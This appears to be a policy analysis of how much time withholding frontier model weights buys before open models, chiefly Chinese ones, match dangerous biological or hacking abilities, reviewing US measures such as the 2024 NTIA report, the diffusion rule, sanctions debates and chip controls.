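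Safety concerns have so far affected what Chinese companies put into their models more than whether they publish them. Alibaba's latest Qwen could be an exception. The company released it without weights after the Commerce Ministry's proposal, and the model had reduced hacking ability. But Alibaba had already withheld the weights of another flagship model that year, probably for business reasons, and those reasons may also explain this decision.

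When a company withholds a model's weights for commercial reasons, it delays open access even if nobody has tested the model for biological risk, but it can easily reverse the decision, as Alibaba did with Qwen 3.8. A company that withholds weights for safety reasons might resist commercial pressure for longer, but only if it notices the danger before releasing them.

The Chinese government could also intervene. Webster thinks it might impose controls if someone demonstrated that AI had helped develop a new pathogen, even in a laboratory. It might require developers to filter training data or strengthen refusals instead of banning open release. Several Chinese experts told him that American companies would probably encounter an extraordinary danger first because they are ahead. Chinese officials would then have a few months to block the release of equivalent open models.

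A warning from American developers would probably not be enough to stop Chinese companies from releasing their best models. Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their biological safeguards in mid-2025, and Chinese companies were still publishing frontier-scale weights in November 2026. The Chinese government has reacted faster to hacking than to biological risk, perhaps because attackers can use the same models against Chinese networks and have already shown what the models can do. Commercial motives are therefore the better guide to what the companies will do over the next year or so, and they still favour publication for most of the start-ups.

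### The delay under three futures

Under the delay formula, only the first developer to publish matters. The table shows how long a closed developer would delay open access by withholding a frontier model, assuming a current lag of four to eight months.

| Future | First to publish | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals publish as before | The fastest Chinese developer | 4–8 months |
| One major rival stops | The same developer, or the next one about a month later | 4–9 months |
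| Most rivals stop, leaving only weaker publishers | A developer with a half or a quarter of the resources | 10–20 months |

If one company stops releasing its weights, this adds to the delay only when that company would have published first. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on Chinese AI and national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with strong open-weight systems. The gaps between their releases can be short. If Moonshot had withheld Kimi K3 in July, users would have waited only about a month for GLM-5.3, an open model of similar general ability.

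The gap can be longer for a particular skill. GLM-5.3 was the only open model in Anthropic's September tests that took full control of a program. If Z.ai had withheld it, open access to that skill would have come more than a month later, and possibly much later than that. The same could happen in biology if one developer were well ahead of the others.

The figures for the third future are rougher. They assume that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability halves every six months, as it did for the image classifier that Pilz and colleagues cite. A developer with half the budget of today's Chinese leaders would then reach that level six months later than they would, and one with a quarter of the budget twelve months later. Adding these delays to the present lag gives a total of 10 to 20 months. The remaining publishers might take longer still, because some of them, such as Thinking Machines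 Lab, now learn from Chinese open models.

The delay would grow much longer only if nearly every strong developer stopped releasing its weights. If six of the seven stopped and the seventh kept releasing models only a month or two behind the best of theirs, the delay would barely change. Seven competing companies are unlikely to stop independently, so it would probably take a government order. The order would have to stay in force, and Western developers such as Mistral and Meta could still end the delay by publishing comparable weights.

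Suppose, using invented numbers, that the delay from withholding weights is 6 months if rivals publish as before (60% likely), 7 months if one major rival stops (30%) and 15 months if most do (10%). The average delay is about seven months (0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.1 × 15 = 7.2). A government that planned on 15 months would have a 90% chance of getting seven months or less.

Chinese developers could also keep releasing models but remove hazardous biology from the training data, as Moonshot did with hacking. Open models would then gain biological ability later than general ability. The delay could be modest, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than the previous Kimi model despite the filtering.

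## US government assessments of restricting open weights

No US body appears to have estimated how many months a restriction on open weights would delay open access to a dangerous biological capability. US officials have considered such restrictions since 2023, but they have argued mainly about innovation, trade and hacking. As long as Chinese start-ups publish their best models, an American restriction can lengthen the delay only by slowing those companies down or persuading them to stop.

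### The Commerce Department's 2024 report

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of powerful models with published weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reported on 30 July 2024. It recommended that the government watch for risks but not restrict the open-weight models then available, according to NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024).

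NTIA considered only marginal risks. In a chapter of the report, NTIA's *Background*, it counted a risk as marginal if it met three conditions:

- Models with published weights pose more of it than closed models do.
- Large AI models pose more of it than smaller ones or other technologies, such as search engines.
- Future open releases would add to the risk from weights that are already public.

NTIA also warned that the existence of one unsafe open model does not make it wise to publish another.

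NTIA examined two public-safety risks, one of which was that open models would make it easier for non-experts to produce biological and similar weapons. Open models plausibly pose more of this risk than closed ones, since users can remove their safeguards. In 2024 there was little evidence on whether AI helped more than a search engine did. RAND's planning exercise had found no significant effect from using AI, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that it knew of no published evaluation of how much tools such as Evo could help someone design a weapon.

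NTIA's conditions compare a new model with weights that are already public, but not with weights a rival is about to publish. They can therefore help a government judge whether a release adds risk, but not how soon a rival would have created the same risk.

NTIA's *Policy Approaches* counts foreign releases among the drawbacks of restriction. It concludes that if other capable countries do not restrict weights, the risks will persist whatever the United States does. That is right about the long run, but it leaves out the months before a foreign developer catches up, which are the whole benefit of a delay.

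Those months could have mattered in 2024, because an American company then led in open weights. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B a week before NTIA's report. About five months later, DeepSeek published V3, which outperformed the Llama model on most of DeepSeek's own tests. A US ban on publication would therefore have delayed open access to that level of general ability by five months at most. By 2026 the leading American developers kept their best models closed, so a ban would add a delay only if one of them would otherwise have published.

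### What NTIA knew about the lag

NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* says open models will probably match leading closed ones "within months or years". Its evidence is a footnote citing estimates from organisations that responded to NTIA's request for comments.

| Organisation | Estimate of the lag |
|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | About 1.5 years |
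| Unlearn.AI | 6 months to 1 year |
| Stability AI | About 28 months for GPT-2, 8 to 10 months for GPT-3.5 |
| Meta, Hugging Face, EleutherAI | Hard or impossible to estimate in general |

Stability AI's figure for GPT-2 is much too long because it counts GPT-J, released in 2021, as the first open equivalent. Two graduates had published a copy of GPT-2 within six months, and OpenAI released the original within nine. Stability AI sold open models, so it had a commercial reason to argue that the gap was closing. The other figures were reasonable for their time, but they concern general ability. Unlearn.AI suggested that open models might take longer to catch up in fields that need specialised knowledge or data, which could include biology.

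NTIA proposed using closed models as an early warning of what open ones would soon be able to do, instead of restricting weights. It wanted the government to encourage audits of the most capable closed models, and to require them where it had the authority. This was a sensible way to use the lag between closed and open models. However, NTIA recognised that relying on evidence had a weakness, because proof of danger might arrive only after a developer had released the model.

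President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That summer, Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their biological safeguards. This was the sort of early warning NTIA had in mind, but the government did not restrict open weights in response.

### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a rule on exports of advanced chips and some model weights. The rule covered a closed model's weights only if training it took at least 10²⁶ computing operations, and it exempted all published weights, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains that the rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, even if they exceeded the threshold. The threshold would therefore, in effect, rise as open models improved.

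Under the rule, an American company could have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them for everyone. The exemptions make more sense if the aim was to protect an American lead, since there is little point in guarding a model when an equally good one is free. If open models trailed closed ones by four to eight months, the control on each closed model would have lapsed after about that long. The rule would not have lengthened that lag by restricting publication, because anyone could still publish.

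According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the rule also applied to some weights produced abroad with American technology. But because it exempted published weights, it could not stop a Chinese company from releasing a model.

A threshold based on computing power would also have been a poor way to identify dangerous biological tools. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each unit of data, so Evo 2, which has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, needed about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about 2% of the threshold, so the rule would not have covered Evo 2 even if the Arc Institute had withheld the weights.

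The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, said in June 2026 on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the administration was not enforcing the controls on weights.

### From the Action Plan to voluntary testing

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 left developers free to choose between open and closed release and committed the government to supporting open models. The administration hoped that businesses and researchers around the world would build on American models. To address biological risks, the plan relied on screening DNA orders and evaluating AI systems.

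It also called on the government to assess the national security risks of frontier Chinese models. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had published only three such assessments, with delays of weeks or months, according to *Red Lines*, by Daniel Remler for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

The administration moved faster on closed models after Anthropic warned in April 2026 that Mythos was very good at finding software flaws. In June, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary programme for companies to submit their most advanced models for government review.

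On 12 June the Commerce Department also required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards (National Law Review, *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*).

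The order shows that the US government can cut off a closed American model within a day. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 four days later, and the government had no similar way to withdraw it. Blocking foreign access to an American model could slow a rival that was distilling it, but three weeks is too short to have made much difference.

### The sanctions debate after Kimi K3

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office, later alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable and obtained Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips illegally. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on the day of the distillation accusation.

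Senior officials then spent weeks debating options that included sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The officials also discussed which models federal agencies could use. After technology companies objected, the administration backed off for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive.

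The dates give some reason to doubt that Moonshot gained much from Fable. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before Kimi K3 appeared, and Fable was offline for 19 of those days. Lambert also thought Fable came too late to help train Kimi K3. Moonshot could have copied earlier American models, but sanctions that ended its access to Fable would probably not have changed Kimi K3's release date.

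### What the companies wanted and what they sell

On 24 July, more than 70 companies published a letter against what they called "premature restrictions on open models". They argued that restrictions could stifle competition or drive innovation overseas, and that the United States should build its own strong open ecosystem (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*).

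Many signatories would profit from that. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, Microsoft and Google rent out computers to run models on, and Meta publishes some of its own models. The Decoder reports that executives at these four companies worried that OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both preparing to go public, would persuade the White House to protect their market position.

Dario Amodei set out Anthropic's view on 27 July. According to a summary by the AI newsletter Forward Future, he asked the government to keep powerful chips from China, act against large-scale distillation, and test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. Rozenshtein reports that in an essay the month before, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protections against political favouritism.

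Amodei's proposals would hinder the Chinese companies that undercut Anthropic's prices. They also address delay more directly than the companies' letter does, because chip controls and action against distillation could affect when a rival releases its model. The letter's argument about competition does not resolve the concern that someone could use an open model to make a weapon.

OpenAI told the New York Times that open and closed models both have a role, and that Chinese progress in open weights is a reason for a national framework, not an argument against openness. OpenAI has published open-weight models but earns its money mainly from closed ones. The Times, which is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both pressed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, thought the argument was mostly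 about money and market power.

CNAS does not sell AI models. The study was supported by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that also funds work on AI safety. Remler wants the government to judge Chinese models by what they can do, not by how far they trail American ones, because a model that can help with an attack is dangerous even if an American one is better. This is a good reason to set a fixed biological threshold. To know how much time withholding weights provides, officials would also need to know when the best closed and open models crossed that threshold.

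### The August exemption

On 4 August, White House officials told American AI companies that the new testing framework, then unpublished, would not cover Chinese open-weight models. Amodei had wanted it to cover them. The main account is *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times based on unnamed sources.

The exemption makes little difference to when Chinese developers publish. The programme is voluntary, so they could have declined. The government also does not need their permission to test weights that anyone can download. CAISI published its finding on GLM-5.3's hacking ability on 17 September, six weeks after the White House meeting.

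It matters more if the framework also excludes American open-weight models, as MacCarthy believes it does. In Tech Policy Press, MacCarthy opposes a ban on open models but thinks their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks, as other developers would.

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defended a light approach, saying that a regulatory regime would strangle growth and be obsolete within 48 hours. Rules tied to a particular model or test could become outdated quickly, but a fixed threshold for biological ability would not.

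Bessent has proposed an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers largely regulate themselves. AI companies would have significant influence over safety reviews. The regulator might hold back an American model, but Chinese developers would have little reason to obey it.

### Which tools would delay a Chinese release?

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. The chokepoints useful for delaying open access come before a model's weights are published, when its developer still needs chips, money or outputs from a stronger model.

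| Tool | Effect on when a Chinese developer publishes | Effect on Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing American weights | None directly, though rivals have less to build on | Fewer American open models |
| Sanctions or trade blacklist | Later, if they cut off chips or money | Firms avoid the listed company's models |
| Ban on cloud companies dealing with Chinese developers | Later, if the developer trains on American servers | Fewer Chinese models on American services |
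| Federal procurement rules | None | Agencies use other models |
| Chip controls | Later, by an uncertain number of months | Chip makers lose sales |
| Action against distillation | Possibly later; nobody has measured it | More identity checks on customers |
| Agreement with China | Could stop it | Depends on the terms |

Controls on American weights would face a legal objection as well as the practical one. Some organisations told NTIA that publishing weights is protected speech, as some courts have held for source code. Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that there is no general right to distribute weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections. A court could suspend a new rule for longer than the four to eight months the rule was meant to gain.

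The controls could also leave users with little besides Chinese models. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that ending American open releases would probably not slow China and would push universities, start-ups and governments worldwide towards Chinese models. This is a strong argument against restricting ordinary American models with Chinese equivalents. It is weaker for a frontier model with a new biological ability, because users would have no Chinese equivalent to switch to until a rival caught up.

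Blacklisting a company makes it harder for American firms to supply it, but does not stop it from publishing models. The Commerce Department put Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, on its trade blacklist in January 2025, and the company later published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The listing may have delayed those releases, but it did not stop Z.ai from competing. Moonshot reportedly gets much of its computing power through an agreement with Alibaba for about 20,000 Nvidia chips, so a measure that covered only Moonshot could leave that supply in place.

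Rules on hosting and procurement mostly affect law-abiding users. An American hospital would stop using a banned Chinese model, but someone planning an attack could download a copy from a foreign site. Hosting rules might have some limited effect on the largest models, which few people can run at home. NTIA noted that these models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, where legal orders work better. But someone could still rent ordinary servers and upload the weights privately, unless the cloud company checked what its customers were running.

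Restricting open weights would place a heavy burden on legitimate users. National Law Review reports that Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter in mid-2026, and that Alibaba's Qwen models were the basis for about 40% of new adapted models on Hugging Face.

Chip controls are the American tool most likely to delay a Chinese release. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every six months and computing power is the only obstacle, cutting a rival's supply by 20% would delay it by about two months (6 × log₂ 1.25). Smuggling would shorten the delay, and if a company already has the chips for its next model, the cut would only delay the model after that. Chip shortages also give Chinese start-ups a reason to publish weights, so tighter controls could delay their releases but also make them more likely.

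### Talks with China

An agreement with China could in principle stop a Chinese release directly. The administration put off hard measures while it prepared for President Xi Jinping's visit in September 2026. After the summit, Axios reported that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI. The United States also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

An incident channel could help the two governments respond to an outbreak or a dangerous model. It does not require Chinese companies to withhold weights, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. China's proposed export controls may eventually have more effect. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke interprets them as a sign that the government is not closing off open models now but could do so later.

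The two governments would find it easier to agree on a narrow rule than on open weights in general. Each could promise to delay publication of any model that crosses an agreed biological threshold, which would not affect most commercial releases. They would first need a shared test, and each would have to trust the other's results or be able to repeat them before the weights became public.

### The missing estimate for biology

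NTIA came closest to asking how much time restrictions could gain, but it estimated the lag in general ability rather than biological ability. CAISI has since produced better estimates, also of general ability. The diffusion rule used computing power as its measure, and officials' reported arguments for sanctions in 2026 concerned chips, distillation and competition.

*Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, a privately written policy framework from 2026, starts from biological risk. It proposes four levels of US action against open models, most of them only if the government finds the risk unacceptable, for example after standard tests of dangerous abilities. That condition is sensible, but by the time the government makes such a finding about an open model, it will usually be too late to delay that model's release.

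CAISI already has much of what it would need to estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones in biology, including the private biology questions it asked GLM-5.2 and several American models. If it also graded the answers for accuracy and tested older closed models with their refusals switched off, it could identify which closed model GLM-5.2 matched and count the months between their releases.

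Remler recommends that the Commerce Department publish its risk assessments within 72 hours of a Chinese model's release. CAISI took 22 days with GLM-5.2, so meeting that deadline would have given defenders 19 more days. To give them months, the government would have to test the closed models first and publish a forecast of when open ones will catch up.
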